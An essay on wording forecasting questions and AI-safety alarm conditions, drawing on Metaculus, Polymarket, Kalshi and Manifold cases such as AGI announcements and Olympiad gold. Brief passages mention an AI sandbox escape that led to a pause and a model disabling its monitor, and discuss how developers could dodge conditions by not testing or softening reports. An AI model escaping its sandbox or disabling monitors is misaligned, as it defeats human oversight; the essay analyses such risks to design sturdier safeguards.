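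AI improved greatly over those years, yet the expected date of a fairly modest milestone ended up roughly where it began. From October 2025 to March 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved six months later, while the date for general AI moved ten months earlier. If forecasters had simply become more pessimistic about AI, both dates should have moved later. One explanation is that the weakly general median had come to depend on whether anyone would bother to run tests based on an old Atari game and a defunct chatbot contest. Another is that many people forecast their own idea of AGI and only some read the criteria. The medians don't show how much each contributed.

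The question was still open in mid-2026, when Metaculus put a quarter of the probability on a date before September 23, 2026.

An alarm condition with this wording would have misled people, because anyone who checked it would have learned that it had not fired and might have taken that as evidence about AI progress.

### The stricter question and the 2022 tournament

The general AI question fixes some of these faults. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the Metaculus question, lists its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges instructed to unmask it. Given a suitable robot body, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent. It must average 90 percent on a large question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75 percent in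 every subject. It must also solve 90 percent of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt.

For the Turing test and the model car, one demonstration is enough, and a "sufficiently similar" one will do, so the question can still resolve if a particular contest ends. The committee of the author and two experts votes on the weakly general question only if people disagree about a system. On this question, its vote is one of three ways to resolve it, along with a demonstration and a developer's statement, and whichever comes first counts. The committee could therefore resolve the question even if no laboratory ever tested a system on the Ferrari kit.

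The two datasets have no such allowance. A developer that publishes only its average on the first one leaves the 75 percent rule unchecked, because a score below 75 percent in any one subject fails it. Most AI companies sell nothing close to a robot that builds toy cars from written instructions.

People also disagree about whether the criteria match the headline. On the small Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, the price in spring 2026 implied a 76 percent chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the first qualifying system AGI. Most of the tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to manage a month-long project. A system could also do most office work but leave the question open because it has no robotic hands.

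The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used tests from both questions. It kept the two-hour Turing test, the question-and-answer test and APPS, and replaced the model car with *Montezuma's Revenge*, again with a limit of 100 hours. Hadshar reports a median date of 2060 among the superforecasters who answered and 2046 among the experts. On the same day, October 31, 2022, Metaculus's medians for its two questions were 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters gave a date before 2035 about a 5 percent chance.

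We can't attribute the 20-year gap between the superforecasters and Metaculus's stricter question to the criteria, because different people answered under different incentives. But an answer of 2060 could mean that AI will be slow to acquire these abilities or that nobody will assemble the proof, and these have very different implications for anyone preparing for advanced AI.

One alternative is to replace the tests with human judgment, which can still be used after a contest closes but is far easier to sway. The same tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave that a 20.5 percent chance by 2050. The Manifold market on weakly general AI relied on agreement among "industry experts," and one trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased.

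### "All," "any" and the rules in between

Suppose an alarm condition requires a model to pass four tests, and today's best model would pass them all. The alarm then goes off only if people run every test. If each test has an 80 percent chance of being run within a year, independently of the others, the chance that people run all four is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the alarm would more likely than not fail to go off that year even though it should.

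A condition that requires all four tests to be passed fires on the date the last one is passed, while a condition that requires only one fires on the date of the first pass. If one of the four has no chance of being run, the "all" condition has no chance of firing, however good the models become.

Both Metaculus questions require a single system, which slows testing further. If results could accumulate across models, the chance that people had run all four tests after two years would rise to 85 percent. If a new model comes out every year and testing has to start again, the chance is only 65 percent.

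"Any" conditions fail in the other direction. Suppose each test has a 10 percent chance per year of a misleading pass, for example because the model had memorized the answers. With four such tests, an "any" condition would give a false alarm in about one year out of three. The rules in between do better than either extreme:

| Rule | Chance that people run enough tests in a year | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
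|---|---|---|
| All four | 41% | 0.01% |
| At least three | 82% | 0.4% |
| At least two | 97% | 5% |
| Any one | 99.8% | 34% |

Dropping one requirement doubles the chance that the alarm sounds when it should, and false alarms remain rare. A three-out-of-four rule could also still have been met after the Loebner Prize ended. The 80 and 10 percent figures and the assumption of independence are only illustrative. If one organization runs either all four tests or none, the chance that all four are run is 80 percent instead of 41 percent. If at most one test is missing each year, it is 20 percent. A single body responsible for all four tests is therefore better than four separate groups that are each fairly reliable.

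There is a case for requiring a system to pass all the tests. The weakly general AI question uses four tests as evidence of generality, and a system that passes three and fails the fourth may not be general. Similarly, if a dangerous capability needs four separate skills, a system with only three may lack that capability. Someone writing an alarm condition for this reason should keep the rule and work much harder to make sure that people run every test.

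### Making someone run the test, and naming its successor

If nobody runs the tests that a Metaculus question depends on, forecasters wait longer for their scores. The problem is more serious when an AI company has promised to pause if its model passes a test, because the company then has a reason not to run it. Leaving the test to outsiders doesn't fix this, since they may lack access or money. Karnofsky's "limit evals" have the same weakness unless the promise also commits somebody to running them.

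So an alarm condition should require a named party to run each test on specified models by a deadline, and to publish the result whether or not the model passes. It should tie the deadline to each model's release, because a slow test can finish after a stronger model is already out, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trials. It should also say what happens if the party misses the deadline, because otherwise a company can avoid setting off the alarm by being late. Testing a model on an Atari game costs very little, but a trial in which amateurs attempt laboratory work is expensive, so a condition that relies on one should say who pays.

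Alarm conditions should also define what counts as a test's successor because it would be pointless to require an obsolete test to be run forever. The four clauses of the weakly general question handle replacement very differently. The Winograd clause accepts any comparable dataset on which people score 90 percent or more, a property anyone can measure. The Loebner clause accepts a test of the same type but doesn't describe the type. The SAT clause specifies exams from a fixed range of years, however old they become. The *Montezuma's Revenge* clause names one game and no alternative, and it is the only test still outstanding on Mollick's tally.

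Adding "or a comparable game" would not have been enough, since the tester who built a simpler game for Operator could have claimed that it was comparable. The clause would need to specify what makes a game a good test. It might accept any commercially released game that the system has not trained on, in which random play scores nothing and human beginners typically need more than ten hours to see every room. For the Turing test, the question could specify the number of judges, the length of the conversations and the share of judges that the program must fool. Some of these details will turn out to be wrong, but they are much easier to agree on before anyone knows which version the newest model would pass.

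## Naming the source of evidence, and what happens if it fails

After someone runs a test, the resolver still needs a source for the result. Question writers usually name one with a phrase such as "according to NASA." The phrase may mean that they want to know what NASA will publish, or that they want to know how hot the year was and trust NASA to measure it.

Metaculus distinguishes questions about what an institution does from questions about a fact that the institution estimates. How many electoral votes a candidate wins according to the Electoral College is a question about what that body does, since its count is the result. How many people die of COVID-19 in the United States according to the CDC, the federal public health agency, is a question about deaths, and the agency's figure stands in for a number that nobody knows exactly. Both questions contain the words "according to," so that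 phrase doesn't show which kind the writer meant. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* assumes that forecasters are predicting the true answer unless the question's author stresses otherwise, and it asks moderators to check that such questions list fallback sources.

By default, when Metaculus administrators judge a question's source defunct, obsolete or inadequate, they try to replace it with a functional equivalent, meaning another source that does the same job. The question's writer can override this by stating that the question resolves as ambiguous if the source disappears, or that it tracks one source "regardless of publications by other sources."

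The default is risky in an alarm condition if the company bound by the condition is the one replacing the source. Deciding that a source has become inadequate takes more judgment than checking whether a website is offline, and a company could use that judgment to drop an evaluator whose results it disliked. Replacement also requires an equivalent source. Several agencies measure global temperatures, but there may be only one record of an AI company's internal tests.

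### The "best AI model" markets

Polymarket regularly runs markets on which AI company or model is best, and it settles them with a public leaderboard called LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. An optional correction called style control adjusts the scores for factors such as length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer more accurate.

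This source is about as good as a question writer could hope for, since it is public, numerical and frequently updated, but Polymarket has still had to keep adding clauses to its resolution criteria.

| Market date | What decides | Style control | Tie-break | If the source is lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Highest score | On, with a parallel market off | Company name, alphabetically | Another source |
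| December 31, 2025 | Highest score | "Default (style control on)" | Company name, alphabetically | Another source |
| April 17, 2026 | Highest score | Off | Model name, alphabetically | Another source |
| May 8, 2026 | Highest rank | Off | Unrounded score, then model name | Another source |
| September 7, 2026 | Highest rank, ignoring "AutoEval" models | Off | Unrounded score, then model name | Resolves to "Other" |

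The website Accrue reproduces many of these rules. The 2025 market in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* used only style control off. A month later, Polymarket ran two markets set for the same minute, noon on September 30. The one in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* had style control on, and Google won it. Polymarket's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30* belonged to the version with style control off. "Top AI model" could therefore have had two correct answers at that minute. The December wording in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, "default (style control on)", would have contradicted itself if the default setting had changed that month.

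The alphabetical tie-break looks arbitrary, but it leaves no room for dispute. The problem is that it might apply often. By April 2026 traders were betting on individual models, and Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* lists "claude-opus-4-6" and "claude-opus-4-6-thinking," two versions of one Anthropic model. At one point traders priced the "thinking" version at about 95 cents and the plain one at less than one cent. If the "thinking" version had scored 1,504.4 and the plain one 1,503.6, and the site had displayed both as 1,504, the plain version would have won because its shorter name comes first alphabetically. Three weeks later, in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?*, Polymarket switched from score to rank and added unrounded scores as a tie-break ahead of the alphabet, so with those scores the "thinking" version would have won a tie on rank.

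By late August, the leaderboard used in Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 7?* had a new address, and Polymarket was excluding any model marked "AutoEval," even if it displayed a rank. The label presumably marks scores that don't come from human votes.

Polymarket gives no reasons for these changes in its rules, and no public dispute clearly prompted any of them. The unrounded scores and the AutoEval exclusion look like fixes for particular problems, but someone may have spotted those problems in advance. Either way, each change applied to new markets, which are easy to open. An alarm condition meant to last for years has no next edition a month later in which to fix the wording.

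Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract uses the same leaderboard, but a company qualifies if its model ranks first on any day before the deadline. The ranking is checked at 10 a.m. each day, and a tie doesn't count. If Google and xAI were tied, the early Polymarket rule would have paid the people who bet on Google, while Kalshi would have paid nobody who bet on either company. A daily check suits an alarm condition better than a check on a single date, because a developer who knows that date can withdraw or restrict a model shortly beforehand.

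### When the source disappears

If the leaderboard is offline at the appointed time, Polymarket keeps the market open and uses the first check after the site returns. This is sensible for an outage of an hour, but during an outage of two weeks a new model might come out, and the market would then settle on a ranking that did not exist on the date in its title.

Permanent loss of the source is harder to handle, and Polymarket has done it in three ways. Most of its rules, including those in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, switch to "another resolution source" without naming it. The question can then still be resolved, but someone would choose the replacement after everyone could see which company each candidate source favored. The September 2026 market would resolve to "Other," meaning a model not on the list. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena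 Score by December 31?* would resolve to No.

A default of No is quick and leaves nobody any discretion, but it lets a website's closure settle a question about AI. If the leaderboard closed in November while its best model was one point below 1,550, the market would resolve to No, implying that no model reached 1,550 that year, which might well be false. Traders can allow for that risk. People who rely on an alarm condition usually just read the answer, and they can't tell from "not met" whether someone checked the evidence or it was no longer available.

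Kalshi's TOPAI contract names only LMSYS, the research group that started the leaderboard, as its source and includes no fallback. Instead, a general rule lets Kalshi designate a new source and change the contract's specifications after trading has begun if something materially affects the original source's reliability or transparency. The new source has to be objective and verifiable, and Kalshi announces the change on its website. This power is broader than Metaculus's default, and it works partly because a regulator oversees the exchange. A company that gave itself the same power in its safety policy could rewrite its own alarm condition.

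Another Kalshi practice worth copying as it stands is to give a source's web address without making it binding. *AISPIKE*, an older Kalshi contract on leaderboard scores, states that the address it gives is only for convenience. The leaderboard has since moved more than once. In January 2025, Mousterou (2025) noted that Polymarket was using a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and by September 2026 Polymarket was citing arena.ai. The score market still cites lmarena.ai, so a trader holding No shares could argue that the named source no longer exists. The argument is weak because the leaderboard continued under another name, but the words "or its successor" would have prevented it.

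Kalshi also ignores revisions to the scores after a contract expires. A similar rule in an alarm condition would stop a developer from undoing an alarm by correcting its report a month later. It would also prevent the correction of honest errors, so the condition might allow corrections that an outside evaluator confirms.

### When the evidence is a form of words

Metaculus advises against conditions that are met only if a particular person or organization says a particular thing. Its examples of poor questions include when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election will concede, and whether any body of the US government will conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. People in such positions are under heavy pressure, and those reluctant to make the statement often choose vague or softened words. Metaculus has found that broad criteria don't solve this, and that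 the result is often a polarizing debate and an unsatisfying outcome. It makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms, and otherwise prefers questions about concrete actions or information.

Both prediction markets ignored this advice with AGI. On January 5, 2024, Kalshi certified a contract on whether OpenAI would claim to have achieved AGI, according to *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Kalshi's federal regulator. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts, lists a version titled *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* Its one-sentence test is whether OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, which makes OpenAI the only source of evidence.

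Polymarket has used the same wording three years in a row for its markets on whether OpenAI will announce AGI. To resolve Yes, OpenAI or an official representative must announce that it "has created" an AGI. Polymarket will use official information from OpenAI first, but also "a consensus of credible reporting." The market in Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* had $907,000 in trading volume. OpenAI made no such announcement in 2024 or 2025, and a No share cost 99.9 cents in late trading in Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. In May 2026, Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) showed a 14 percent chance.

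OpenAI then launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." A reporter asked if this was a formal declaration. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman replied that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept," and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

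A holder of Yes shares on Polymarket has a decent case, because Brockman is an official representative, an AGI era presumably requires an AGI, and the headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI said its model marked the start of that era. A holder of No shares can answer that Brockman was invited to announce AGI and didn't. Polymarket gives no rule for when the press and the company seem to disagree, and ClearMarket, a site that reviews the wording of such contracts, lists the market as having no committed source.

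The risk of relying on press reports became clearer in November. At a conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked whether the company had achieved recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better versions of itself). He said that, as with AGI, there was no clear line, and that one couldn't simply say AGI was absent before and had now suddenly arrived. A clip of his answer spread online as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

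Kalshi's later contract on any company reaching AGI handles both episodes easily. The rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* require an explicit statement that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like," "AGI-level," "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't qualify, and by the same logic neither does "AGI era." To keep out shell companies, at least two of the listed news organizations must have covered the company's finances or profile. These rules define an announcement well, but they have little to do with what any AI can do. A company that needed publicity could settle the contract with a press release. If a company instead described a system that does every job better than people and called it "superintelligence," the contract would stay open.

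By contrast, the Manifold market *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* also counted hints, meaning actions that OpenAI had reserved for the case where it had achieved AGI. A remark like Brockman's might have qualified if the market had run past 2025. The creator admitted that nobody could define a hint in advance, promised to judge it subjectively, and stayed out of the trading to avoid a conflict of interest. This approach catches softly worded claims, but the result is useful only to people who trust the judge.

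*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a clause in the two companies' contract from 2019 onward. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Under a 2023 agreement, the trigger became systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. From October 2025, an independent expert panel was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies dropped the contract's link to technological progress on April 27, 2026.

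The panel suited that contract because OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI, and Microsoft needed protection from a false declaration. An alarm condition usually creates the opposite incentive, because the developer would have to pause if it declared that the condition had been triggered. A panel that has to wait for that declaration might never meet.

### When the developer holds the evidence

Kalshi bars anyone who works for a contract's named sources from trading it. That rule can't work for an alarm condition whose only evidence is the developer's own report, because the developer is also the party that would have to stop.

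Another Kalshi contract, *AIPAUSE*, pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, "for safety reasons." The evidence is whatever those four companies release, plus reporting in *The New York Times*. OpenAI's pause after the sandbox escape in August 2026 is the kind of event the contract describes, and the reason for it became public. If a company paused for the same reason but called it a scheduling change, the outcome would depend on whether the *Times* found out. Altman's remarks in November are a harder case. According to 金融界, he also said that OpenAI could have gone further with self-improving AI but chose to slow down because it couldn't guarantee safety. Kalshi doesn't define a pause, so a reader has to decide whether slowing down counts.

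A developer can avoid meeting a condition by declining to test, withholding the result, or describing it softly. Requiring the test by a deadline addresses the refusal to test. A reporting duty can address soft wording if it sets the form of the report as well as the date. The developer would publish the number of runs and the number in which the model did the specified thing. It would also answer the condition's question as worded, such as "Did the model disable its monitor in at least 1 percent of runs?", with a yes or no signed by a named executive.

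This would take staff time and create other problems. Some results, such as those of weapons tests, are unsafe to publish in full. An executive who has to sign will consult lawyers, who will push for a narrower question before the company adopts the condition. A company that must report whatever it finds also has a reason not to look very hard, so a reporting duty without a testing duty could make things worse.

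A second source helps when the first withholds results or reports false ones. On November 6, 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Several days before Anthropic reversed itself, readers could already compare this finding with the company's lower estimate from August.

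A second source requires money and access for the evaluator. It also requires a rule for disagreements, which Polymarket's AGI market lacks. Suppose a developer would report a real crossing half the time and an evaluator would catch it 60 percent of the time, independently. If either report is enough, the alarm fires in 80 percent of real cases. If both are needed, it fires in 30 percent, and the developer has a veto. Accepting either report also causes more false alarms. If the false positive rate is 1 percent for the developer and 5 percent for the evaluator, the combined rate is about 6 percent, compared with 0.05 percent if both must agree. The 80 percent figure is probably too high, because an evaluator who works from the developer's data will miss some of what the developer hides.

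The strongest clause counts silence as evidence. How much silence should count depends on how often innocent companies are silent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has crossed the threshold, that a company whose model has crossed it publishes on time half the time, and that other companies do so 95 percent of the time. If the deadline passes without a report, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold rises to 53 percent:

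(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

If 40 percent of innocent companies miss the deadline, the figure is only 12 percent, barely higher than before. A strict reporting duty makes silence more informative because companies with nothing to hide get used to publishing on time.

Evidence can be missing for reasons unrelated to what it would show, as when the US government shutdown left one of FutureSearch's machine-written questions without data. A company may also refuse to adopt a condition that treats a late report the same as a dangerous model. A milder condition would set a smaller response for a missing report. If none appears within 30 days of a model's release, the company stops training the successor until it publishes one. A company with a good result could publish it and resume training in an afternoon, but one waiting on a slow laboratory trial would lose weeks of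 training for a delay that may not be its fault.

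## Wording against intention: the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad result

Even with a reliable source and prompt reporting, an event can fit the purpose of a condition but not its wording, or the reverse. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best high school mathematicians. That was exactly the score needed for a gold medal. For years, several forecasting platforms had hosted differently worded questions about an AI gold medal. After the result, some of these questions resolved Yes, one resolved No, and others stayed open.

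### A forecast with its consequences written in advance

The best-known forecast came from an argument between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected fairly smooth progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected sudden jumps. In late 2021 they looked for a disagreement that the next few years would settle. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in one of the years 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent, and Christiano later treated the figures as exactly 8 and 16.

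Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit of credit, so someone who had trusted their models equally would then give Yudkowsky's twice the weight of Christiano's. If no AI did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits. A reader objected that a 1-bit shift was far too large for one question. Christiano largely agreed, since each of them had thought about the problem for only a few hours.

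Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his broader AI forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) would rise from 25 percent to about 40 percent. His probability of a "hard takeoff," a very fast jump from roughly human abilities to far greater ones, might rise from 30 percent to 50 percent.

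These figures also imply that, with an 8 percent chance of gold, his estimate for 2040 should have fallen to (0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92 ≈ 0.237 if no AI had won, a drop of just over one percentage point. People should be reassured very little when an alarm they didn't expect to go off stays silent.

He also said that a bronze or silver medal would not count, and put the chance of one at perhaps 20 percent. In July 2024, Google DeepMind won silver by solving four of the six problems. According to Willison, people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Someone who had only promised to be impressed if an AI "did well" would have had to decide that summer whether this qualified.

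A second forecast depended even more on its wording. Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. He would have preferred to choose that problem after seeing all of them, but thought it better to commit to a procedure in advance. The procedure selected problem 6 by default, but switched to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024, Google's system solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the procedure selected problem 3, which the system had failed to solve. In 2025 the procedure selected problem 6, which neither company's system solved, so Christiano lost only on the gold medal.

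Updates written in advance can become outdated. By July 2025, many people in the field already put more than 40 percent on transformative AI by 2040, so keeping a promise to move "to 40 percent" would have meant lowering their estimates. Christiano's change from 25 to 40 percent doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. A promise to double the odds would have stayed useful longer, since someone at 50 percent would move to 67. But a fixed multiplier also becomes outdated, because news should change estimates less once people expect it. Traders had already pushed the main Manifold market on the question above 80 percent at one point before the contest.

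Christiano had also said that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction." That case occurred, but he hadn't said how much more limited the update would be.

### One result and many questions

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Early in 2025, traders argued about whether a new OpenAI model could meet this condition by scoring gold on the 2024 problems. One quoted the requirement that the AI be built before the contest and could see no way to interpret it that would let this count. Another thought it would settle the bet "at least in spirit" if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the problems. A third worried that one of the two men would eventually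 agree that the spirit of the bet had been met but deny that its exact terms had. Christiano ended the argument by saying that he would judge only by the 2025 contest, using his original criterion. The market resolved Yes on December 9, with his confirmation.

He could have done more to contest the loss. His summary of the bet required a gold medal "under time controls etc. of grand challenge." The IMO Grand Challenge was a set of rules researchers had proposed for such a test, and one of them required the AI to be open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky had already dismissed this rule as a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said that he was forecasting the technical capability. But neither winning system was open source, and the loser could have argued that "etc." included the rule.

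Polymarket had a market that sounds almost the same. It would resolve to Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of 2025, but one of two named sources had to demonstrate that an AI had won its challenge or prize. The sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, a prize for openly shared models funded by the trading firm XTX Markets. Neither announced a winner. The market's total volume was about $1 million, and a No share cost 99.9 cents in the last recorded trades. A price isn't an official outcome, but almost nobody was still betting on Yes five months after two companies had announced gold-level scores.

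In September 2025, Polymarket opened *Nothing ever happens AI edition*, a market on whether the year would end quietly, which listed an AI gold medal among the events that might still occur. The next year's market, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, repeated the old rules. According to its page, official graders gave perfect scores in July 2026 to systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Yes still traded at 15 to 22 cents, probably because traders had read the rules. Only about $10,000 had changed hands, so a few careful readers could have set the price.

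Kalshi used nearly the same sources. In its market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets would verify the outcome. Before the 2025 contest, a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that AI's chance was about 30 percent on real-money markets and about 70 percent on Manifold. Another trader guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI. Different crowds may explain some of the gap, but any of these prices quoted as "the chance that AI wins gold" probably also reflected a clause about sources.

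Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) has the open-source requirement in its title, which made it hard to misread. The question was therefore still open after the July result, with a forecast of August 2026. In *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a LessWrong user borrowed the Metaculus criteria for a private bet but dropped the open-source condition, and added that a closed system would be preferable. The two sides also named an adjudicator in case they couldn't agree.

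One Manifold market was resolved against its wording, or at least against one reading of it. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) asked whether the public would be able to use a model to produce gold-level solutions once the problems were online. Within days, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported doing so with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that was already public. The market's creator resolved it No anyway, because the prompts contained hints and each solution came from many attempts. The creator explained that the purpose was to keep information about the problems from reaching the model. On the loosest reading of the text, someone could paste in a correct solution, ask the model to repeat it, and claim gold.

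The creator also offered a way to be proved wrong, promising every Yes bettor twice what they would have won if the same prompts and models earned gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems. The creator conceded that a better question would have asked whether an AI would produce its solutions on the days of the contest, which is much closer to the question's purpose than "publicly accessible" was.

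A condition can also be met exactly as intended and still give little information. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, to show that the 2025 paper was unusually lopsided. Five problems were rated 25 or lower, within reach of AI systems from earlier that year, and the sixth was rated 50, harder than anything an AI had solved. Almost any system with ability between those levels would have scored 35. Epoch AI had warned beforehand, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), that the score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do. Epoch AI credited the systems with reliability because they solved five problems without a logical gap, but the medal was a weak test of whether AI could do harder mathematics, which is what Christiano had wanted to know.

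### Gold without entering the contest

Metaculus ran a similar question, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The median forecast from 41 people was November 28, 2025. The question resolved as February 3, 2025, when no contest was taking place.

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, a market that followed the Metaculus outcome, reproduces the Metaculus rules. The AI needed a gold-medal score under conditions substantially equivalent to those for human contestants. It had to use the most recent contest, and could not have seen the problems or used data from after the contest. In February 2025, OpenAI published results for an early version of its o3 model on the 2024 contest problems. The model scored 395.64 out of 600, and gold required about 360. It generated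 1,024 answers to each problem, and a simple rule chose 50 to submit, the limit for contestants.

The system that OpenAI entered in 2024 scored 213 points and finished in the 49th percentile. It would have passed the gold threshold with 10,000 submissions per problem, which the rules don't allow. So the AI win that counted for the question came about five months after the contest, from a model that had never entered it, on a test that its developer ran.

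The wording allowed all of this. A model could take the latest contest after it was held, provided it hadn't seen the problems, and "earn the equivalent of a gold medal" doesn't require a medal. Christiano's criterion for mathematics, that the AI must exist before the contest, would have excluded it. One trader in the Manifold dispute had cited the Metaculus rules for informatics as an example of how the mathematics market should work. Both rules are defensible, because a late test can show what a model can do but relies on the developer's word that no answers leaked into the training data.

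The evidence was public from the start, but Manifold's copy of the question stayed open until April 18. A trader who finally pointed to the result was disappointed that nobody there had noticed. An alarm condition could also be met without anyone noticing if nobody has the job of checking it.

### A killing at sea

Geopolitical questions have the same difficulty, even without machines. Tetlock and colleagues list clashes in the East China Sea among the subjects of the tournament that began in 2011. In December of that year, a Chinese fishing boat captain stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death during a boarding in the Yellow Sea. Someone asking about a lethal clash in those waters is probably worried about war. The stabbing was lethal and one side was a government force, but a fisherman resisting arrest is little evidence of whether navies will start shooting.

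Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation* (2018), written years later, addresses much of this. It covers a confrontation between the military, militia or law enforcement personnel of China and those of another country, and a single death on either side is enough. The officer would count as a victim, but the captain would count as an attacker only if he belonged to China's maritime militia. The question's background notes that some members of Chinese forces once posed as fishermen. It is also unclear whether the location qualifies, because some maps treat the Yellow Sea as part of the East China Sea.

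Question writers have handled such cases by adjusting the rules. An earlier version, Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2018, will a confrontation in the South or East*, required three deaths, which excludes most brawls. A question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative about Chinese forces opening fire excludes warning shots, water cannons and ramming. If reports don't mention intent, or disagree about it, the shooting counts. That default is worth copying in an alarm condition, because a company whose model disabled its monitor will often say that the model didn't mean to, and nobody may be able to establish whether that is true.

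### Rules, standards and who can be trusted

Metaculus favors the written text, mainly out of fairness to the forecasters who agreed to be scored on it. Whenever it can, it follows a reasonable interpretation of that text rather than a strictly literal one. For example, a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030 is obviously about a future detonation, even if the text doesn't exclude the 1945 bombings.

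David Manheim, who objected to OpenAI's perplexity limit, argues for giving purpose more weight. He compares forecasting questions with accounting, where American standards rely on detailed rules and international ones rely more on principles. He thinks detailed rules make sense when we don't trust the people who will apply them, or when we need to predict what they will decide. Forecasters want predictable scoring, but readers want an answer to the question they cared about. A question on COVID-19 cases in early 2020 may end up measuring how fast a country rolled out tests, and a reader who wanted to know about the disease then gets the wrong answer even though the wording is clear.

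Lawyers have a similar debate about rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the main difference is timing, because lawmakers decide what a rule requires in advance and courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to apply, which makes it worthwhile for common situations such as driving. For rare and varied events, waiting to see what happens may take less work.

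Drafters should write most of the content of an AI alarm condition beforehand, even though they will waste effort on situations that never arise. Kaplow's argument seems to favor standards, since alarms should be rare and may come in forms nobody has foreseen. But waiting saves effort only if the person who decides afterwards is reasonably neutral and has time to decide, and a company judging its own condition during a crisis is not neutral and is short of time. Manheim's two reasons for detailed rules also apply, because outsiders have little reason to trust the judge and need to predict the response.

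### Testing the compromise

Manheim's compromise is that intent should decide between interpretations when the wording is unclear, and should change nothing when the wording is clear. One forecaster objected that people disagree about what is clear. A question that seemed completely unambiguous to this forecaster and to its author had confused someone else. The table applies the compromise to the cases above.

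| Case | Does the wording cover it? | Does it fit the apparent purpose? | Result under the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet | Unclear, because of "etc." | Yes | Met |
| Polymarket's 2025 market | No, if the named sources control the headline | Yes | Not met |
| Manifold's public-access market | Yes, if heavily prompted solutions count | No | Depends on whether that is clear |
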